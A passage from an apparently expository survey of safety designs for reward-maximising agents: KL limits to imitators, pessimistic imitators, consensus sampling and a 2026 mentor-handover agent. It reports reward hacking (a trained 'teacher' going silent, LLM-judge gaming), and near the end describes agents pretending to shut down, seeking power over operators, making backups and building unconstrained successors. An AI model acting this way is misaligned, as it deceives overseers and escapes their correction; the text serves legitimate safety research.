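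With a limit of 20 nats, the agent diverged heavily from the imitator at the start to establish the silence, after which staying silent required very little further divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, which again required a large divergence only once. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of its permitted divergence to make them more likely, with moderate success.

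GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against base model | 11.3% against 88.7% | 4.0% against 96.0% |
| Budget 10 against base model | 15.3% against 84.7% | 29.0% against 71.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% against 82.3% | 14.3% against 85.7% |

The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points. More optimisation produced a worse and simpler teacher each time, even though the KL limit held throughout.

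When the researchers doubled the episode to 512 tokens and kept the total budget fixed, the average divergence per token halved. Even so, the teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 and rose with a budget of 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

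### Which steps the experiment tests

The argument behind Theorem 1 has four steps. An imitator assigns some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. A reward maximiser can build its policy from those actions. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, because "maximise this" is a short description. An imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, most of all in new situations.

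The experiment supports the second step most directly. An agent found a behaviour that Mixtral rarely produces and made it routine with only a small KL divergence. Continued silence also added little KL divergence, which fits the claim about simple behaviour. The third step remains untested, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal here, but being optimal is not what makes it simple. The experiment also did not present the agent with an unprecedented event and check whether its behaviour changed.

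The evidence for the first step is indirect. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted the conversations. If it is right, the agent was more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the training data but within 10 nats of the model that imitates them, much as in the example of the button.

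A later experiment with a more typical set-up also found that the penalty gave little protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a judge, which was a second language model. Ratings from a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with the trained models scoring well in training without giving good answers. This matches the practical worry but does not show that Theorem 1 is the cause, since a penalty can also fail because it is too weak.

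The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* asks whether keeping a policy close to its base explains why language models seem to find bizarre ways to score less often than the game-playing programs of the 2010s did. A reply suggests that the penalty for moving away from the base mostly works sentence by sentence, so it keeps the text sounding natural but a model can still write reasonable paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.

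### A pessimistic base policy

Cohen and colleagues' remedy keeps the KL limit but replaces the base policy with the pessimistic imitator of 2022, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any model in the imitator's top set. They call the new principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The proof takes two lines. As long as the demonstrator's true policy $\pi^d$ is in the top set, the minimum cannot exceed the true probability, so $\pi^i(a \mid h_{<t}) \le \pi^d(a \mid h_{<t})$ for every action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, and therefore

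$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^i) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi^i}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi^d}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^d).$$

Any policy within 20 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 20 nats of the demonstrator. The true policy stays in the top set for ever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight, as Cohen and colleagues had already proved for the imitator on its own.

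In the button example, both models are in the top set if $\alpha$ is 0.01. The true model gives pressing a probability of 0, so the minimum is 0, the penalty for pressing is infinite, and the agent can no longer exploit the 2% of doubt.

This guarantee is only as strong as a KL limit to the demonstrator herself. If she would cause an accident with a probability of one in a billion, a budget of 20 nats allows an agent to raise that probability to about 97%. The protection is complete only for things she would never do. Cohen and colleagues accordingly conclude that if the demonstrators never attempt something, a faithful version of this method could prevent even a superhuman planner from doing it.

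### Refusals and human help

Disagreement within the top set also makes ordinary behaviour use more of the budget. In the example, the true model gives probability 1 to the demonstrator leaving the button alone, but the false one gives this only 0.5. Leaving it alone therefore uses $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, at each step. An agent with a budget of 20 nats could take 28 such steps before it had to stop. In the extreme case where every action has probability 0 under at least one model in the set, no policy fits any budget.

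Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the agent to refuse to act. If an interrupted task counts as zero reward, the agent has a reason to act whenever its budget permits. Ideally a person takes over when it refuses. In the example, two answers from the demonstrator are enough to remove the false model from the top set.

The 2022 theorem that requests for help become rare applies to an imitator that acts on its own predictions. It does not limit how often a reward maximiser would need help. Such an agent may steer towards situations the demonstrator would never have reached, where the models have had less chance to learn to agree.

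The problem is worse in language because a text consists of so many choices. If the top models overlap by 90% at each token, an imitator that takes the minimum of their probabilities token by token has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of producing 100 tokens without a query.

### Attempts at a practical version

Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question how to approximate the pessimistic imitator tractably. A group of separately trained networks might stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important hypothesis.

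The closest practical relative is *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which builds on work on copyright protection. It gives an algorithm for combining $k$ models when at least $s$ of them are safe but nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws a complete answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$. If it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains. For any definition of "unsafe", the probability of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average probability of one from the $s$ safest models.

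With $s = 1$ and a single round, this algorithm returns each answer with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, and otherwise returns nothing. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule for a fixed set of models. It takes little compute because the algorithm evaluates only the answers it draws, not every possible text.

Comparing whole answers also leads to fewer refusals. Suppose two models disagree slightly about 100 yes-or-no choices, with one giving each "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.6. Taking the lower probability at each choice leaves the same three in 100,000 chance of an answer as before, while taking it over complete sequences leaves about 31%. With 1,000 choices, the chance for complete sequences falls to about 0.1%. Kalai and colleagues call this lack of overlap between models a central limitation and expect better results for short or tightly specified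 answers.

The researchers tested the method on images from three sources. Two generated ordinary pictures with the Janus-Pro-7B model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, with $s = 2$, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when it ran for one round and on none when it ran for four. The third source was easy to detect because it gave probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to any other, and the researchers call the test a sanity check. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) develops the approach for models that may collude, and requires that the group can always eventually return an answer, even a risky one.

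Consensus sampling does not maximise reward or learn from a demonstrator's answers, so it would supply only part of the remedy. Another possible part is to use several base policies at once. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyses this setting. If training averaged the penalties from two base policies, the penalty for an action would be infinite if either policy gave it zero probability. But networks seldom give exact zeros. If one policy gave the action a probability of 0.5 and the other gave it 0.000001, the average penalty would be the same as if its probability were about 0.0007, far above the lower of the two.

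Other researchers apply pessimism to the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes training several reward networks and using the lowest score, which helps as long as at least one network does not overrate a bad answer. Mohammedalamen et al. (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use a group of networks to represent uncertainty about the reward and choose a policy that is robust to it. Neither method can detect a mistake that all the networks share. Bengio et al. (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate guard that would search for pessimistic but plausible hypotheses and reject an action if those hypotheses made it look too dangerous. They leave a practical version as an open problem.

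### How much better than the demonstrator?

In online discussion of the paper, one critic remarked that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can judge unfamiliar results better than unfamiliar behaviour, and would reward a cure for malaria even if they could not imagine taking some of the steps towards it themselves. A third was less sure that imitation limits an AI more than human reward does, since a situation strange enough to make normal behaviour unclear may make the right reward unclear too.

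Cohen and colleagues accept that the limit could hold back superhuman ability, and aim for an agent that is "decently" superhuman without being catastrophic. For example, suppose a chess player finds the best move in a difficult position one time in ten. An agent held close to her can always play it, using $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, of its budget each time. A budget of 20 nats allows eight such moves, which might well win the game, but it doesn't allow any move that she would never consider.

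## A pessimistic AIXI made by widening the range of possible rewards, 2026

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, published by Ebtekar and Cohen in April 2026, keeps AIXI's way of choosing actions but lets the agent's world-models predict rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose. The true rewards still lie between 0 and 1. The resulting caution is similar to that of the pessimistic agents of 2020 and 2022, but it comes from AIXI's ordinary average over models instead of a minimum over a top set of them.

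With the wider range of possible rewards, an agent that has earned about 0.7 at every step can gain at most 0.3 more per step from trying something new, but might lose hundreds. In business, "golden handcuffs" are pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving.

The example of the box and the camera shows how much the range matters. Testing the camera hypothesis had a value of about 0.75 and honest work had a value of 0.7. Suppose the agent also suspects that covering the camera brings the lowest possible reward forever. If the lowest reward is 0, the agent has to give this outcome a probability of about 7% before honest work looks better. If the lowest reward is −999, a probability of 1 in 19,000 is enough.

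### When a mentor takes over

Most of the time the agent acts like AIXI and follows the plan with the highest value in the mixture. It plans as though no mentor will ever take over. At each step it checks the value of its best plan, and if that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action instead.

Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ at every step from now on, whatever it does. Its best plan is then worth at most

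$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p,$$

since no future is worth more than 1. This is −1 or lower once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, a credence of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor, even if the agent is otherwise sure of the maximum reward.

A model that predicts a very low value for just one action has a different effect. Suppose the third model in the 2020 example, which has a weight of 0.03, predicts −999 for the novel action instead of 0. That action then has an average value of about −29, so the agent takes the familiar one without help. The 2020 agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would still ignore the third model.

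A strong enough belief in punishment can paralyse AIXI permanently, as it does under a dogmatic prior. With the pessimistic agent, the mentor can keep acting when the agent finds no acceptable plan, and each step without punishment is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted punishment.

The mentor also acts at random times, because otherwise the agent would never learn how much reward the mentor's policy can earn. At step $t$, unless a mentor is already in charge, the agent starts a "rollout" with probability $t^{-1/3}$. It picks a mentor at random, if there are several, and lets that mentor act for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the probability of starting a rollout is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million, while the length grows from about 115 steps to 230. With longer rollouts, the agent sees more of the future that matters to it. The share of the total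 weight on rewards after the end of a rollout falls from about 32% at step 1,000 to 10% at step one million.

The rollouts slowly become rare. With these settings, mentors still choose about 70% of actions around step one million, 25% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

### Measuring novelty by where a program can stop

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how novel a moment is by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history one symbol at a time and halts exactly at that moment. They use this measure to prove that the agent avoids unprecedented events.

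Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare this to telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. A direction like "the 4,817th exit" gets longer as the number grows, while "the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't recognise that exit when they reach it. A moment therefore has low stopping complexity if something simple to describe has just happened for the first time.

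The idea comes from *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016), in which Vovk and Pavlovic wanted a theory of prediction without probabilities. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they represent a law of nature by the observations that would refute it. The complexity of a moment is the complexity of the simplest law that fails at that moment. They treat low complexity as the mark of a rare event, when a forecaster can be forgiven for being wrong.

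Such moments must be rare because each program can halt only once in any history. There are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so fewer than 1,024 moments in a history of any length have a complexity below 10 bits. Andreev and colleagues show that this counting property and the fact that the complexity can be approximated from above together characterise the basic version of the measure, up to a constant.

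Ebtekar and Cohen also use the stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$, the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of the history $h$. If some 20-bit program halts there, this probability is at least $2^{-20}$. Along any one history, the stopping probabilities add up to at most 1.

The measure does not distinguish important novelties from trivial ones. The step number $2^{30}$ has a short description, so a program can easily halt there. With a large enough $L$, the agent hands control to a mentor at that step even if nothing else has changed.

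### Why the optimiser doesn't go first

The safety theorem is that a mentor acts whenever the stopping probability of the current history is high enough. The proof uses a group of programs in AIXI's mixture that each begin with a fixed $k$-bit instruction to run two further programs side by side. The first is an ordinary world-model, and its output is what the agent sees. The second, the alarm program, reads the history as it grows, and once it halts, the reward is $-L$ forever.

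Random bits start with the fixed instruction with probability $2^{-k}$. The world-model that follows is as random as any other program in the mixture, so together these programs have predicted the past as well as the whole mixture has. The alarm program halts exactly now with probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. The agent must therefore believe in permanent punishment, starting now, with a probability of at least

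$$2^{-k}\, M_{\text{stop}}(h).$$

If the agent's belief in punishment is at least $2/(L+1)$, the value of the best plan is at most −1 and a mentor takes over. Suppose the instruction takes 10 bits and a 20-bit program can recognise the event that has just happened, though real programs would be longer. The agent's belief in punishment is then at least $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, so an $L$ of about two billion is enough to make the mentor take over.

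The same calculation applies to an action the agent is still considering. If the action would itself complete an event that an alarm program can recognise, its value is −1 or lower. The optimiser acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never takes such an action.

To apply the theorem to a particular event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether a history satisfies $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen show that for some constant $C$, the optimiser never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so, provided that

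$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}.$$

As in the 2020 precedent theorem, the designers need only a limit on the complexity of $E$. Here the program that recognises $E$ may take any amount of time to run.

A larger $L$ also protects against repetition. The optimiser can cause the $n$-th occurrence of $E$ only if $n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2$ exceeds $L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $L$ is a thousand times the minimum for $E$, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences, so a single mistake by a mentor doesn't free the agent to repeat it.

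If the mentors are short programs, "an action that no mentor would ever take" is a simple event. Since no mentor can cause this event, a large enough $L$ ensures that the agent never takes such an action. This guarantee is less likely to hold with a human mentor, because a program that identifies what a person would never do could be extremely long.

### The price of a large L

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the $L$ that the designers need. It also doubles the limit on how often the agent asks for help. If the true rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps on which a mentor takes over for safety is at most

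$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment.

The bound depends on how quickly the agent stops expecting negative rewards. Whenever a reward turns out not to be negative, the hypotheses that predicted a negative one lose weight. Over the agent's whole life, the probabilities it gives at each step to a negative next reward add up to at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ in expectation, or about 21 if $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-30}$. The corresponding limit for a reward $s$ steps ahead is $s$ times as large. A plan can be worth −1 or less only if its discounted probability of negative rewards is at least $1/L$, so these limits also bound the expected number of steps at which the agent's plan is worth that little.

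With $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-30}$, the upper limit is about two million steps, or almost four years of a mentor's time if the agent acts once a minute. Protecting against events that take ten more bits to describe raises this to about 4,000 years. In the example with an $L$ of about two billion, the limit is 4.5 trillion steps. The agent may need far less help, but the theory does not determine how much less.

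The actions that the theorem forces on the mentor are only a small part of this allowance. Stopping probabilities add up to at most 1, so with $L = 999$ at most 500 moments in any history can meet the theorem's condition. The rest of the allowance covers other times when suspicions make the agent hand over to the mentor.

The agent also loses reward while it learns. Ebtekar and Cohen compare its value at each step with that of the best mentor from the same position. For any margin $\varepsilon$, the expected number of the first $T$ steps on which the agent is worse by at least $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so the share of such steps goes to zero. Like the 2020 guarantee, this one does not protect against traps.

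The proof bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls by a quantity that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}\ln T$. The average shortfall per step is then at most of order $T^{-1/6}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so reducing this bound tenfold takes about a million times as many steps. The constants are also large, because the main term grows with $L^2$. For a single mentor and the settings above, until about $7 \times 10^{23}$ steps the bound does not rule out the agent losing all the reward that the mentor would have earned.

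### Compared with the pessimist of 2020

Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that they would have liked finite-time bounds but knew of none for reward in general environments. The 2026 agent has such bounds, though they are weak.

| | Pessimist of 2020 | Agent with widened rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a plan | Its lowest value in any model of the top set | Its average value over all models, with rewards down to $-L$ |
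| When a mentor acts | When a sampled mentor policy looks much better than the worst case, or the worst case is 0 | When the best plan is worth −1 or less, and during random rollouts |
| Chance that the agent is first to cause $E$ | At most $(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$ | Zero if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$ |
| Need for mentors | The probability of asking goes to zero, at no known rate | A finite expected number of safety steps, plus exploration of order $T^{2/3}\ln T$ |
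| Reward | At least matches the mentor's in the limit, at no known rate | Falls short of the best mentor's by $\varepsilon$ on fewer than about $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ steps |

The difference in the third row comes from averaging. The 2020 proof fails if misleading data push one particular warning out of the top set. In the 2026 agent's mixture, every world-model has copies with warnings, and the average counts all of them, regardless of which model is true or how lucky the agent has been.

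The safety proof does not require the true environment to be among the hypotheses. Only the limits on handovers and lost reward depend on that assumption. An agent whose prior fits the world badly might need a mentor far more often, but it would still never be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event. One value of $L$ covers all such events, while the 2020 theorem requires a separate allowance for each.

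The 2026 agent asks the mentor for help sooner in an emergency. In the fire example, the 2020 pessimist had about a 41% chance of asking at each step. For the 2026 agent, the first sight of smoke is a simple event that has never happened before, so with a large enough $L$ the agent asks at once. The event "two steps after the first smoke" is nearly as simple, so the mentor keeps control for a while. How long depends on how far $L$ exceeds the minimum.

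### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Widening the range of rewards makes a technical detail of AIXI more important: how much the probability missing from its semimeasure is worth.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They prove that death, after which there are no more percepts or actions, is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 for ever. An agent with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore avoids certain death if it can still earn something. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally changes nothing, but if it makes every reward negative, the same agent seeks death, because 0 is then the best result available.

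If rewards range from −999 to 1, death (the end of the interaction) has a value of 0, which is close to the maximum. An agent that expected negative rewards in the future would prefer death to continuing. Martin and colleagues suggest using this preference as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

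There is another reading, proposed by Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A program that stops printing may simply have nothing more to predict, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a chance of death. They treat the missing probability as ignorance. The mixture $\nu$ then stands for a whole set of ordinary probability distributions, called a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. The value of a plan is its lowest expected utility over the set:

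$$\oint u\,d\nu = \min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)} \int u\,dp,$$

where $u$ is the utility of a history and $\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the credal set. The quantity on the left is a Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that don't add up to 1. It is pessimistic because all the missing probability goes to the worst futures still possible.

Suppose a plan has probability 0.8 of a reward of 1 at every step, and the other 0.2 is missing. If death is worth 0, the plan has a value of 0.8. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst case gives the missing 0.2 a reward of 0 forever, so the Choquet value is also 0.8. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always give the same value when the lowest possible reward is 0. But if rewards can fall to −999, the Choquet value drops to −199, while the value under the death reading stays at 0.8.

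Treating missing probability as ignorance can also make an agent bolder. In an example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but each use of the risky action has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by one half, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. If the ending is treated as death, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the risky one has a value of 2/3. If it is treated as ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which is a reward of 1 forever because no reward in this world is lower. That raises the Choquet value of the risky action to 4/3, so the agent takes it. The worst case depends on the lowest reward the agent thinks possible, which Ebtekar and Cohen change.

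The safety proof works under both readings because it assumes only that no future is worth more than 1. The limit on handovers also allows for both, because it counts a missing reward together with the negative ones. But an agent that treated missing probability as ignorance would probably ask for help more often, because it would count every program that stopped printing as a possible disaster.

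One mathematical advantage of the Choquet value is that a computer can approximate it from below, with estimates that only rise, for suitable utilities that are never negative. Under the death reading, this approximation can fail when some rewards are negative. The advantage does not directly improve the known anytime algorithms for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also warn that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and that a principled way of restoring the missing probability might be better. The 2026 agent does not depend on whether ignorance justifies pessimism, because its designers choose a pessimistic range to produce cautious behaviour, whether or not such large losses are likely.

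### Limits of the handcuffs

No computer can run the agent as defined, because it uses AIXI's full mixture. The 2020 method of restricting the hypotheses to programs with limited running time would help, but Ebtekar and Cohen expect the result to remain very slow. They hope that developers can adapt neural-network training if networks succeed by approximating Solomonoff's method, but Sterkenburg disputes that networks succeed this way. Experiments would also have to show whether any value of $L$ makes an agent both safe and useful in a realistic task.

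Like the 2020 pessimistic agent, this one avoids good novelty along with bad. If a result requires more skill than any mentor has, and a short program can recognise that result, a large enough $L$ keeps the agent from achieving it. More adventurous mentors could set more precedents, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using formal verification to establish that such mentors are safe.

The guarantee also assumes that mentors never cause the disaster themselves, but a mentor may have to take over in a situation it would not have created. A careful driver might never take a mountain road in fog, but could have to take over there after the agent has made a series of individually familiar turns. Mentors who avoid disaster when they make every decision may not avoid it in such cases.

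Widening the range of rewards could also be dangerous because it gives the agent a stronger motive to protect itself. A precaution against losing permanent full reward is worth about a thousand times as much if the alternative is −999 for ever instead of 0. The theorem limits only precautions that would be new, so if mentors routinely make backups, the agent may make them too. It would still hesitate before some increases in scale, since "there are now more than a thousand backups" is also a simple event.

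Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with one that plans as though its off switch did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to guard the switch, but if it learns that its operators expect the switch to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it, it may pretend to shut down when they press it. It might also seek power over the operators so that it no longer has to pretend. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the handover happens inside the agent and doesn't require anyone to press a switch. The mentor can then redirect the agent or shut it down.

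Handing control to a mentor does not restrain other programs the agent has started. Before the handover, the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and the mentor might be unable to stop it. The theorem would rule this out if building a successor were simple to describe and no mentor had ever done it. But a mentor who works with computers starts new programs every day, and a description that separates harmless programs from dangerous successors may be far too long for any practical $L$.
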